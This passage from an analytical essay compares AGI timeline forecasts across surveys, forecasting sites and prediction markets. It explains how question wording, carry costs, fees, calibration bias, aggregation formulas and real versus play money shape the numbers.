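The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also raises the possibility that people thought of occupations as involving physical work and of tasks as mostly mental. Its data are some evidence against this, because respondents don't seem to have been thinking mainly about robots' clumsiness. When AI Impacts asked the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare had 56.

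People may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers replacing everyone. Specialists can make this mistake too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's instructions. The mistake seems to come from the name, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of the economy.

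The order of the questions may matter most. Before estimating a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of one of the hardest jobs to automate and estimate a date for it. Someone who has just estimated 2090 for that job can't sensibly estimate 2050 for all jobs. People asked about "every task" can answer without thinking about the hardest one.

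The form of the answer also affects the forecast, even with the same definition. In 2023, people who named the year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. People who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Since the survey used both forms equally for both definitions, this can't explain the 69-year gap between the definitions. But it matters when comparing platforms, because Metaculus collects whole distributions over dates while Kalshi's traders bet on fixed deadlines.

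These dates are now mostly of historical interest. AI Impacts has published a newer round, from 2024, called *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 a separate panel had also raised its expectations of AI's impact. But even if its dates are wrong, the 2023 experiment shows that similar experts can give very different dates for two definitions that ought to mean nearly the same thing.

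### Do forecasters respond to the criteria or to the label?

Both Kalshi contracts are about announcing AGI, so the label can't explain the 26-point gap between them. Traders clearly noticed that one contract covers "any company" and the other only "OpenAI". But that difference is in the titles, so the gap is weak evidence that traders read the rules underneath.

The Metaculus pair is less clear, because the titles differ as well as the criteria. Only one title includes the word "weakly", and a forecaster who read nothing else would still put the weaker system first. Suppose Metaculus simply averaged everyone's distributions, the same people answered both questions, and some of them gave the same forecast for both. The 34-point gap by 2030 would then come entirely from the others. Even if those others were certain that weakly general AI would arrive by then and general AI wouldn't, they would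 have to make up at least 34% of the crowd. If they were less certain, the share would have to be larger. So a good many forecasters distinguish between the questions, but the calculation doesn't show how many studied the SAT and model-car rules and how many went only by the word "weakly".

The AI Impacts surveys are the strongest evidence that written definitions can fail to control a forecast, but they are also the least like a forecasting platform. Respondents answered once, among many other questions, and had little reason to study a definition. Platform users probably read more carefully, because a trader who misreads a contract can lose money and a Metaculus forecaster can lose points. AGI questions may not resolve for years, though, so those penalties can be long delayed.

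The evidence therefore suggests that forecasters respond fairly strongly to differences that appear in the title, by 26 points on Kalshi and about three years on Metaculus in July 2026. We have no good measurement of how they respond to differences that appear only in the rules, such as a minimum MMLU score or who has to verify an announcement. Metaculus could make one by showing half its forecasters the general AI criteria under the current title and the other half the same criteria under a title that lists the four tests without mentioning general AI. Any large difference between the medians would be due to the label.

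## How much market pricing can add

In June 2026, a Kalshi contract that pays $1 if OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 traded at 45 cents. The buyer pays that price plus a fee now, may wait three and a half years for the dollar, and would then spend it in a world that AGI might have changed a great deal. Even if traders agree exactly on the chance of an announcement, the price could therefore differ from that chance by several cents, though people read it as a 45% chance.

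### Money tied up until the deadline

To quantify carry, suppose a trader could earn an annual return of *r* elsewhere and the contract pays in *T* years. A dollar paid then is worth *D* = (1 + *r*)^−*T* today. If the trader believes the event has probability π, a YES share is worth π*D* today and a NO share is worth (1 − π)*D*.

The trader buys YES only if it costs less than π*D*. A NO share costs one dollar minus the YES price, so the trader buys NO only if the YES price is above 1 − (1 − π)*D*. At any price between these two limits, neither side offers a profit:

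π*D* ≤ price ≤ 1 − (1 − π)*D*.

The width of this range is 1 − *D*, whatever the trader believes.

A trader might think the chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2030 is 45% and be able to earn 4% a year elsewhere. On 17 June 2026 the deadline was 3.54 years away, which makes *D* about 0.87. YES is then worth 39 cents to this trader and NO is worth 48 cents, so the trader has no reason to trade at any YES price from 0.39 to 0.52. If everyone were like this trader, the price could stay anywhere in that 13-point range. Two exchanges could even have prices at opposite ends of the range, and nobody would gain by trading on the difference.

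Kalshi's probability of AGI rose by about 8 points for each year added to the deadline between 2028 and 2030. At that rate, a 13-point difference in probability shifts the AGI date by about 1.6 years. If traders believe the probability is 45%, carry could make the date look up to eleven months too early or nine months too late.

The range is a little too wide if the exchange pays YES holders as soon as OpenAI makes its announcement, because only NO holders would always have to wait for the deadline. If an announcement is equally likely at any time before 2030, YES is worth about 42 cents, and the range shrinks to 10 points.

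Carry can hold the price of an unlikely event further above belief than below it, by as much as (1 − π)(1 − *D*) above but only π(1 − *D*) below. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance within ten years wouldn't trade at any price from 3 to 36 cents. To bet against a 30-cent price, they would have to put up 70 cents and wait a decade for a dollar, a return of less than 4% a year even if they were certain to win. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, an essay by a critic of that site's design, argues that discounting tends to raise prices below 50% and lower those above it, and gives the example of a market with a 3% chance of Jesus returning in 2026.

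The width depends heavily on the return traders expect elsewhere and on whether the exchange pays interest on their positions. The table uses an interest rate of 3.5%.

| Time to deadline | Trader wants 4%, no interest | Trader wants 4%, with interest | Trader wants 10%, no interest | Trader wants 10%, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 days | 2 points | Under 1 point | 5 points | 3 points |
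| 3.54 years | 13 points | 2 points | 29 points | 19 points |
| 10 years | 32 points | 5 points | 61 points | 46 points |

The top row covers contracts that expire at the end of 2026, as seen from mid-June. At 4% a year, carry can explain only 2 points of the 8-point gap between Kalshi and Polymarket on an OpenAI announcement. For carry to explain the whole gap, traders on both exchanges would have to pass up a return of nearly 17% a year because they had better uses for the money.

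### What the platforms pay on open positions

In early December 2026, Kalshi paid 3.5% a year on both idle cash and open positions. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere would therefore give up only 0.5% a year by holding the 2030 contract, which narrows the range from 0.39–0.52 to 0.44–0.46. At that rate, the cost of holding the contract accounts for a difference of about three months in the AGI date.

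Kalshi pays the interest only to eligible users in the United States whose balance averages at least $250 in a month. It can change the rate at any time, so someone who buys a 2030 contract today doesn't know what it will earn in 2028. For a trader who expects the interest to stop next year, the appropriate range is closer to the original 13 points.

Interest at the ordinary market rate may also be too low for the people whose trades matter most. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a post by a Manifold user, points out that good bettors expect to make money from other bets. If they can earn 10% a year that way, 3.5% on a slow contract doesn't compensate them, and the range is still 19 points wide. Patient traders who are content with 4% can profit from prices that busier traders ignore, but they need enough money to move the price, and they have to keep watching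 a contract on which nothing may happen for years.

Polymarket pays more, but only on eligible markets, where its "holding reward" was 4% a year in December 2026. Polymarket says the reward is meant "to keep long-term pricing accurate", so the company evidently considers carry a real problem. In March 2026 the eligible list had thirteen events, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI wasn't on the list, so its holders bore the full cost of carry. This hardly mattered for a contract with a deadline at the end of the year, but it would matter much more for a 2030 contract.

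According to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), the site introduced interest payments of 5% a year on positions in January but soon removed them, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. Instead, Manifold lends users 1–3% of the value of their positions each day without interest, and takes the mana back when they sell or the market resolves.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that such loans barely help. Its example is a 100-mana bet on a coin toss that pays in a week, made by someone who discounts the future by 1% a day. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to them without loans and −6.6 with loans. The arithmetic is right, but a week is too short for the loans to do much, and at that discount rate mana would lose 97% of its value in a year. Loans help much more on bets that last several years, because a trader who gets back 1% of the remaining stake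 each day has 97% of it after a year and can bet it elsewhere. For our trader with a 45% belief and a 4% return, free loans at that pace would reduce the range from 13 points to about 1.

Limits on borrowing undermine this. Free users can't borrow more than their equity in total, or more than 5% of it on one market, and the people who reach the total limit tend to be the most active traders. In a comment under Manifold's announcement, one such trader described owing 126,000 mana on a net worth of 121,000. Because they were short of funds, they had raised the profit they required before betting from 1.8% to 4%. They were watching a three-year market with a return of over 5% but had no mana left to bet on it.

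The same trader had been making about 4,000 mana a month, or roughly 40% a year. Someone who could keep earning that, and who believed AGI had a 45% chance by 2030, would not trade at any price between 14% and 83%. This trader is one heavy user whose profits came partly from borrowed mana, so 40% is far too high for Manifold as a whole. But the example suggests that the traders best able to correct a long-dated AGI market may have the least reason to trade in it.

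Manifold offers loans only in markets with more than ten traders. Its market on whether OpenAI would claim AGI before 2027 had ten, so it did not qualify.

Some users doubt that the time value of mana is the real obstacle. One commenter on the margin-loan post blamed the lack of feedback on distant markets and wondered whether Manifold would still exist in 2029. The fear that a site will close affects prices much like a higher interest rate. A 5% yearly chance of losing the whole position, whether YES or NO, widens the range about as much as adding five points to *r*.

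### What a dollar is worth after AGI

A YES share in an AGI contract pays only if AGI has arrived. If money is worth less in futures with AGI than in futures without it, YES shares are worth less than the probability of AGI implies.

Let *m* be the worth of a dollar if AGI comes, relative to its worth if it doesn't. Leave carry aside for a moment. A trader who buys YES at price *q* gains 1 − *q* if AGI comes and loses *q* if it doesn't. The bet breaks even when π*m*(1 − *q*) = (1 − π)*q*, which gives

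*q* = π*m* / (π*m* + 1 − π).

| Worth of a dollar if AGI comes (*m*) | Break-even price when belief is 45% |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.62 |

With *m* at 0.5, the price is 16 points below the belief, which equals a two-year difference in the AGI date on Kalshi's slope. Substituting the break-even price for π in the carry range includes the effect of carry. Without interest, a break-even price of 0.29 then becomes a range from about 0.25 to 0.38.

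#### Below one or above one?

The usual case for *m* below 1 comes from the economics of interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers AI that either makes the economy grow by more than 30% a year or kills everyone. People who expect either outcome save less, because they would have little use for an extra dollar if they were much richer and none if they were dead. Interest rates then have to rise to attract savings.

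In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish write this as *r* = ρ + σ*g*, where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people discount the future (including for the risk of death), *g* is economic growth and σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises *r* from 3% to 31%.

The same assumptions suggest rough values for *m*. When σ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. At 30% growth, spending takes nearly three years to reach twice what it would have been at the model's ordinary 1.8%. So *m* = 0.5 is reasonable for a few years after AGI transforms the economy, but not for the day it arrives. Chow and colleagues' model also assumes a 15% chance that transformative AI is unaligned and ends humanity. If that outcome would come before the contract paid, and money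 otherwise kept its value, *m* would be 0.85 and the price would be 41 cents.

There are also decent reasons to put *m* above 1:

- AGI might take the trader's job. Someone who expects to lose their salary when AGI arrives could sensibly pay more than 45 cents for a contract that pays at that moment, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. Chow and colleagues accept that unequal gains would weaken the effect on interest rates, but argue that rich investors count for more in asset prices.
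- Wealth might buy influence. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete to be wealthy before AI arrives, because the gains from it go to people in proportion to their wealth. A dollar in hand at that point is worth more than its ordinary purchases. In this model interest rates also rise, to 10–16%, so high rates don't by themselves prove that *m* is low.
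- Money might buy new things. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Cheaper televisions make an extra dollar less useful to someone who already has three of them. But if AGI leads to a treatment for ageing, people might want money more than they do today.
- A disaster might leave survivors. People save more when they fear becoming poorer, and Chow and colleagues concede that disasters short of extinction are thought to lower interest rates for this reason.

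For the contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, *m* is probably close to 1, because they pay on an announcement, and OpenAI could announce AGI without any immediate change in prices. Suppose one announcement in five came with upheaval that halved the value of money, and the rest changed nothing. Then *m* would be 0.9, and a 45% belief would support a price of 42 cents. A contract on superintelligence, or on AI doing every job, would need a much bigger correction.

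#### A check from the bond market

If investors generally believed in a low *m* and an early AGI, bond yields should be higher. Suppose they gave transformative AI a 45% chance of arriving before 2030 and thought a dollar would be worth half as much if it arrived. A bond that pays $1 at the deadline would then be worth 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 = 0.775 of its value without AI. Over 3.54 years, that discount adds seven percentage points to the annual yield.

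Nothing like this has happened. Long-term rates after inflation never went above 5% in Chow and colleagues' data, which end in 2022. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of rapid growth hadn't appeared in interest rates. Rates don't even seem to rise on AI news. Andrews and Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that yields on long-term US bonds typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks.

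Suppose AI had raised interest rates by one percentage point a year, which is a high estimate given this evidence. For a 45% belief, the same calculation gives an *m* of 0.92 and a price of 43 cents, so the correction would be two percentage points instead of sixteen.

This limit applies only if bond investors and AGI traders have roughly the same beliefs. Chow and colleagues suggested that low rates mean either that transformative AI is a long way off or that the bond market is wrong. Low rates would also be consistent with AGI being near and *m* being close to 1. A Kalshi trader who expects both AGI and great wealth by 2030 might still buy YES only at a steep discount, whatever bond investors think. But that trader should also be borrowing heavily at today's rates, and few people seem to be doing so.

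### Fees, spreads and thin order books

Kalshi's published trading fee is 0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*) dollars per contract, rounded up, where *p* is the price. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) applied this formula to trades on the exchange and got an average of 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract. The fee is a third of a cent at a price of 5 cents and 1.7 cents at 45 cents. Buyers of either side pay it, so at 45 cents it adds about 3.5 points to the range in which nobody trades, or five months of AGI date. That is more than carry adds for a patient trader who receives Kalshi's interest.

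Polymarket charged no such fee until January 2026. According to Dune, a site that publishes analyses of blockchain data, the fees began with short-term cryptocurrency contracts and some sports, then spread in March to markets on Elon Musk's tweets and other fast-moving categories. The OpenAI contract was thinly traded, so the fees probably didn't apply to it.

Small costs can keep traders from correcting a wrong price if the potential profit is also small. In June 2026, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2031 cost 73 cents, while assuming a constant yearly chance of an announcement implied a price of about 77. Of the apparent four-cent profit, the fee takes 1.4 cents. Carry, the cost of holding the position, takes perhaps another cent or two even after interest, depending on how soon an announcement comes. Without interest, it would take the rest of the profit. With interest,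 the trader is left with one or two cents for tying up 73 cents, possibly for years, and for the risk that the constant-chance assumption is wrong.

The size of Polymarket's order book limits how much a trader can make by correcting a price. Open offers on the OpenAI contract came to about $9,100 in May. Suppose a trader thought the chance was 10% when the price was 13%, and half of that amount was on offer as NO shares at 87 cents. They could buy about 5,200 shares and expect to make $157. After subtracting carry to the end of the year, the profit is worth less than $60. Someone might make the trade for fun, but that is too little to justify a professional's time reading the resolution criteria.

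*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, a study of Polymarket's order book, makes the general point that less of a trader's information reaches the price when trading costs are higher. For example, someone who learns a fact that should move the price by two points won't trade on it if trading costs three points.

The error from thin trading has no clear upper limit, unlike the error from carry, because it depends on who is trading at the time. Polymarket's OpenAI contract swung four cents in May, which seems a fair allowance for the error in any single price from a small AGI contract. Averaging prices over a few weeks should remove most of this error, but it would not do the same for carry and fees.

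Costs also allow prices for matching contracts to differ between exchanges. When Gebele and Matthes test whether a pair of matching contracts offers a sure profit, they subtract trading costs but not the interest a trader forgoes until both contracts settle. At 4% a year, that interest is about half a point for contracts that last six weeks. For two AGI contracts that expire in 2030, a trader who receives no interest on the exchanges would need a price gap of 13 points plus trading costs before the trade beat a savings account.

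### Do prices far from the deadline lean towards 50%?

Traders could rationally ignore pricing errors too small to cover carry and fees. Past prices show how large the errors have actually been. Le measured the calibration of prices in 429,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, using 353 million trades up to the end of 2025.

The method fits a slope, *b*, to each group of trades, so that the true odds of an event equal the odds implied by its price, raised to the power *b*. A slope of 1 means the prices are accurate. A slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, so contracts on likely events are priced too low and contracts on unlikely events too high. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. Le notes that this agrees with Page and Clemen (2013), who found that the same bias grows with the time left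 until expiry.

The slope also varies by subject. For contracts with more than a month left, it was 1.74 for sports, 1.73 for politics, 1.37 for weather, 1.36 for cryptocurrencies, 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment. There was no category for AI. A contract on an OpenAI announcement resembles a political one because people with strong opposing opinions bet on it, and a financial one because it concerns a company, so its slope could plausibly be anywhere between 1.20 and 1.73.

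The next table applies the average slope and the political slope to AGI prices from June 2026. It assumes no general bias towards YES or NO.

| Contract | Price | Corrected with slope 1.32 | Corrected with slope 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI before 2028 | 29% | 23% | 18% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI before 2030 | 45% | 43% | 41% |
| Kalshi, any company before 2030 | 71% | 77% | 82% |

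The corrections are large for the early deadlines and small for prices near 50%. A price of exactly 50% doesn't change, whatever the slope, so this kind of bias can't move a median date. It spreads the forecast out, making both a very early announcement and a late one look too likely. The bias therefore matters little when comparing the Kalshi and Metaculus medians, but it does matter when comparing their chances of AGI before 2028.

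Carry pushes prices in the same direction but is too weak to explain slopes this steep. With a slope of 1.73, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a true chance of 81%. Six months before the deadline, carry at 4% a year could explain less than two points of that 11-point gap. Le lists other explanations, including a preference for long shots, poor judgment of small probabilities and disagreement among traders, but the trading data can't separate them. On Kalshi, large political trades were further off than small ones, with slopes of 1.74 and 1.19, but the difference by trade size wasn't reliable on Polymarket.

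These slopes are an unreliable guide to AGI contracts. About half the variation between the groups of trades on Kalshi was statistical noise. The longest category includes everything more than a month from closing, so it groups a contract with six weeks left with one that has three years left. Kalshi's data begin in July 2021, and the calculation includes only contracts that had resolved by the end of 2025, so contracts with several years to run must be rare in the sample. Some lean towards 50% is reasonable to expect in a 2030 contract, but the data don't support a precise correction.

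### Which of these effects reach Manifold and Metaculus?

Metaculus forecasters put up no money, so they face no carry, fees or order book. Someone who thinks the chance is 45% can enter 45% and leave it there until 2030 at no cost. This should make Metaculus less prone to the lean towards 50%, at least the part caused by carry and trading costs. But people misjudge small probabilities even without a market. Le's data include no unpaid forecasts, so they can't show how much of the bias would remain.

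The value-of-money formula also applies to unpaid forecasts, with points in place of dollars. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who enters *q* receives ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. If points matter *m* times as much to them after AGI, their best entry is again π*m*/(π*m* + 1 − π). Great wealth wouldn't obviously make a good score less satisfying, so only the risk of extinction or of Metaculus closing lowers *m* below 1. With a 15% chance of extinction after AGI, a forecaster who cared only about points would enter 41% instead of 45%. Most unpaid forecasters presumably also want to be right about AGI, so this difference of four percentage points is an upper limit.

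Mana, Manifold's play money, can't buy anything outside the site, so an economic boom would do little to its value, but extinction would end its usefulness. Mana tied up in a bet can't be used for other trades, though, and Manifold no longer pays interest to offset this. The automated market maker also charges more for each successive share, which makes large trades expensive, as a thin order book would.

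On Manifold's clock, traders choose among many years, so the lean towards 50% takes a different form. Each year is a long shot, and overpricing long shots would make the years look more equally likely than traders believe, pulling the average towards the middle of the scale. If every year from 2026 to 2049 had the same price, the clock would show 2037 or 2038. In March 2026 it showed 2036 and 2038. Those averages could also reflect what traders actually believe. But a trader who believed in an early date and wanted to correct the clock would have to bet against a dozen or more distant years and leave the mana there until the market resolved.

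## Separating aggregation, participants and incentives

Even when two questions match exactly, as Metaculus's general AI question and Manifold's copy do, the sites differ in who forecasts, how they reward forecasters and how they combine many forecasts into one number. Finding another matched pair doesn't help separate the effects of these differences, because all three change whenever the platform does.

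To separate them, a study has to change one and hold the others fixed as far as possible. There are several ways to do this:

| Design | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Put one set of forecasts through several formulas | Aggregation | People and rewards |
| Have traders state a probability with every order | The form of the answer, and aggregation | People and what they know |
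| Randomly assign people to a market or a poll | Aggregation and rewards | The kind of people |
| Ask two groups the same question on one system | People | Aggregation and rewards |
| Randomly assign people to real or play money | Rewards | The kind of people, and aggregation |

Most of the evidence comes from geopolitics and elections, although one tournament did ask two groups of people the same AGI question.

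### Five opinions, four forecasts

Suppose five people forecast the chance of AGI before 2030, and each also has money in a market on it. The numbers are invented.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI before 2030 | Last forecast | Recency weight | Money in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | This week | 5 | $100 |
| B | 60% | Last month | 4 | $100 |
| C | 35% | Six months ago | 3 | $200 |
| D | 20% | A year ago | 2 | $400 |
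| E | 5% | Three years ago | 1 | $200 |

The median is 35% and the mean is 40%. The recency-weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, pass half the total, which is 7.5 here. That is B's forecast, 60%. The average weighted by each person's money is 30%. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses a money-weighted average like this as its benchmark for a market price, though real prices only approximate it.

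So the same five opinions can produce anything from 30% to 60%, a difference of about three years on Metaculus's July 2026 curve for general AI. With hundreds of forecasters, the formulas would usually give closer results. The results still diverge if people who forecast recently expect AGI sooner than those who did so long ago, or if rich traders disagree with poor ones.

Metaculus has described its community prediction as a time-weighted median. It has also calculated a second forecast, the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records and then extremises the result, pushing probabilities away from 50%. A common method is to raise the odds to a power greater than 1, the same correction used for market prices that lean towards 50%. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 65% and 35% becomes 28%. The median date again does not change, but the gap between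 two platforms' probabilities for 2030 can widen.

### Old forecasts and rich traders

Someone can enter an AGI date on Metaculus and never update it. The general AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,900 later. The 400 or so newcomers must have forecast since then, but the totals don't show how many of the original 1,499 have updated.

Recency weighting limits the influence of old forecasts, and the movement of the median gives a rough idea of how much influence remains. In October 2025 the curve implied about a 35% chance of general AI before November 2030, and by July 2026 it gave 50%. If some forecasters hadn't updated since October and still averaged 35%, while everyone else averaged 60%, the old forecasts would account for 40% of the weight, assuming the site took a weighted average of the distributions. The median of the up-to-date forecasters would then be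 about a year earlier than the displayed one. The old forecasts can't account for more than about three-quarters of the weight, because the others would then have to average more than 100%.

In a market, anyone can profit from correcting an out-of-date price, though in a small market nobody may bother. A more distinctive feature of markets is that traders with more money have more influence on the price. This should make prices more accurate if traders got their money by forecasting well, but they can also get it in other ways. In *Superforecasting* (2017), a book review, Bayesian Investor recalls scoring well in two seasons of a large forecasting tournament by exploiting weaknesses in the automated market makers, without learning much about the issues.

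OpenAI didn't announce AGI in 2025, so AGI contracts for that year paid traders who had bet NO. Some were sceptical about AGI, but others may have expected it in 2028 and had equally good reason to bet against 2025. The payout made both groups richer without showing whose view of 2030 deserves more weight.

### Markets against polls

The best experiments on aggregation come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports the first of them, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned them to a market or to polls. Traders used play money and competed on earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores. According to Penn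 Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, teams had up to 15 members, and the comparison left out the "superforecasters", the top 2% from earlier seasons.

In both seasons, the market was more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions, and a question about AGI in the 2030s is still near its start.

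Random assignment probably made the groups similar at the start, but they then diverged because team members could talk to each other and traders had no teams. Bayesian Investor also notes, from the paper, that the traders were less active and that each began the year with the same amount of play money, so good forecasters had little time to build up more than the others. A market where winners keep their money for years might do better. The experiment compares two whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the formula.

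#### Traders who also stated their beliefs

Another of the project's experiments comes closer to isolating the formula. In the tournament's third year, 535 people randomly assigned to a market had to state their probability of the event each time they placed an order. The price and the stated beliefs therefore came from the same people, looking at the same order book. The data covered 113 yes/no questions, open for an average of 102 days, and about 37,000 completed orders. Participants received a $250 gift card for taking part in enough questions, but no money for being right.

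The Brier scores below run from 0 to 2, twice the scale used for Bosse's matched questions, and lower is still better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremised | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The market looks clearly better than asking people when their beliefs are simply averaged, but asking people looks slightly better when the full formula is used, although a difference that small could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). Both comparisons start from the same beliefs. Discarding old beliefs produced nearly half of the improvement. The researchers chose the formula's settings using data from an earlier year, so they hadn't tuned it to get this result.

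Averaging the market price with the combined beliefs was more accurate than using the price alone, and this time the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004). The traders had useful opinions that their trades didn't fully express. A site like Manifold could collect these opinions by asking for a probability with each bet. The answers would also help show how much of its gap with Metaculus comes from the aggregation formula.

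Prices did better than stated beliefs when a question was about to resolve and the buying and selling prices were close together. Stated beliefs did better further ahead, and their advantage grew by 0.014 for each extra month before the question resolved. Unmatched orders, which don't change the price, didn't seem to explain this advantage, because adding the beliefs attached to them didn't make the combined forecast any more accurate. Traders' reluctance to tie up money didn't seem to explain it either, because stated beliefs were mainly better at telling which events would happen, rather than at correcting prices that were too close to 50%.

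Most of these results concern accuracy, but one shows a bias. During the first half of the time a question was open, both prices and stated beliefs tended to overestimate the chance that the event would happen. When the price implied a chance of 41% to 50%, the event happened only about a quarter of the time. If AGI forecasts have the same bias, dates on both kinds of platform are too early, and comparing the platforms won't reveal the error.

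#### Who forecasts matters more than the system

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compares superforecasters with all the other forecasters on each of two kinds of system in the tournament's final season. The superforecaster crowds were less than a third the size of the others. All four groups forecast the same 136 questions, and the table shows their Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

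| System | Large ordinary crowd | Small elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

On average, changing the crowd improved the score by 0.045, while changing from a market to a poll improved it by 0.015, which could have been chance (*p* = 0.13). Even a simple average of the elite polls had a 15% lower (better) score than the full formula applied to the ordinary polls.

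The comparison between the two elite groups is less reliable than the one between the ordinary groups, because the researchers didn't assign the elite forecasters at random. Of the 107 who had been superforecasters the season before, 85 chose the polls. Most of the newly qualified superforecasters stayed with the type of system they had used before. If the better forecasters preferred polls, the polls would look better than they are. This matters less for the difference between elite and ordinary forecasters, which was about the same on both systems.

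Manifold uses an automated market maker, while Kalshi and Polymarket use order books. The project had also tested this difference a year earlier, by randomly assigning 664 people to an order-book market and 679 to one with an automated market maker. The automated market was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders, which favours Manifold's design for an obscure AGI question. However, the automated market had the same liquidity on every question, and both groups used play money, so the result doesn't show how Manifold would do against a real-money exchange.

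### Does real money make a difference?

Kalshi and Polymarket traders can lose real money, while Manifold traders can lose only mana, a play currency. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) summarises three studies of whether this affects accuracy and describes the research as inconclusive. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (2004) found no significant difference in accuracy between real and play money on American football games, and Slamka and colleagues (2008) found the two comparable on soccer. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) also found them comparable on sports, but found real money more accurate on other events.

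Sport is an easy test for play money, because bookmakers publish odds that anyone can copy. An AGI question is more like the non-sports events in Rosenbloom and Notz's study, which gives some reason to trust a real-money price more. But no real-money market covers when an AI will meet Metaculus's criteria. The Kalshi and Polymarket questions are about announcements, so a trader can't simply copy their prices.

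#### The 2024 election

Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi's prices in the 2024 presidential race were more accurate than the leading forecasts based on opinion polls, even though 86% of its traders were male and half were under 30. They used Kalshi's own trading records to test an argument made by critics of the 2024 election markets, that young men who like gambling are a poor sample of voters.

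The prices also didn't follow the traders' apparent politics. Kalshi's trading volume came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of it went to Republican positions. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas was unrelated to the side they bet on. Crane and Strumpf conclude that traders who want a profit set the price, and that it doesn't matter much who else takes part.

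PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, fits this explanation. The limit stops a skilled trader from betting enough to outweigh all the traders who bet on the candidate they prefer. In 2016, registered Democrats there put 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans put 58%. In the 2024 national race, PredictIt scored 0.219 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better. The four markets without such a limit scored 0.166 to 0.185, and the poll-based forecasts scored 0.241 to 0.252.

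These scores cover many days but only one outcome. Someone who gave Trump a steady 59% would have scored 0.168, while someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25. So the national comparison mostly shows that the markets leaned towards the eventual winner and the models didn't. Races in other states add some evidence, though they tend to swing together. Having more money in a market also doesn't reliably make it more accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Clinton and Huang, which found that the most visible market, which also had the most money in it, was the least accurate over the 2024 election cycle.

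The profit explanation also requires enough profit to attract people. Kalshi opened 24 contracts on House races six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. A poll-based model beat the market on those contracts by 0.192 to 0.241. Polymarket's main AGI contract had attracted $78,000 by June 2026, an amount much closer to that of a House race than to that of the presidential race.

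Crane and Strumpf's model gives another reason to doubt that the election result applies to AGI. In the model, a crowd distorts a price only if it has too many people of one type and they also hold different beliefs from everyone else. The distortion is the excess share of that type multiplied by the difference in belief, with each trader weighted by their money. For example, suppose AI enthusiasts supply 70% of the money in a market but would supply 30% in a balanced one, and they put the chance of AGI 20 points higher than other people do. The price would be 8 points too high (0.4 × 20).

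A Democrat can want Harris to win and still think that Trump will, so people's interest in an election can be separate from their forecast. The two are harder to separate for AGI. Many people become interested in AGI because they expect it soon, and they are the ones who open accounts to bet on it.

### Does Metaculus reward shallow forecasts?

Metaculus forecasters earn points and a place in the rankings, and they can gain by forecasting on many questions. One experienced forecaster gave little weight to the site's AI forecasts for this reason, guessing that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting on AI there had done as much work as reading one long report about AI risk. Someone who spends two minutes on an AGI date may enter the last estimate they read.

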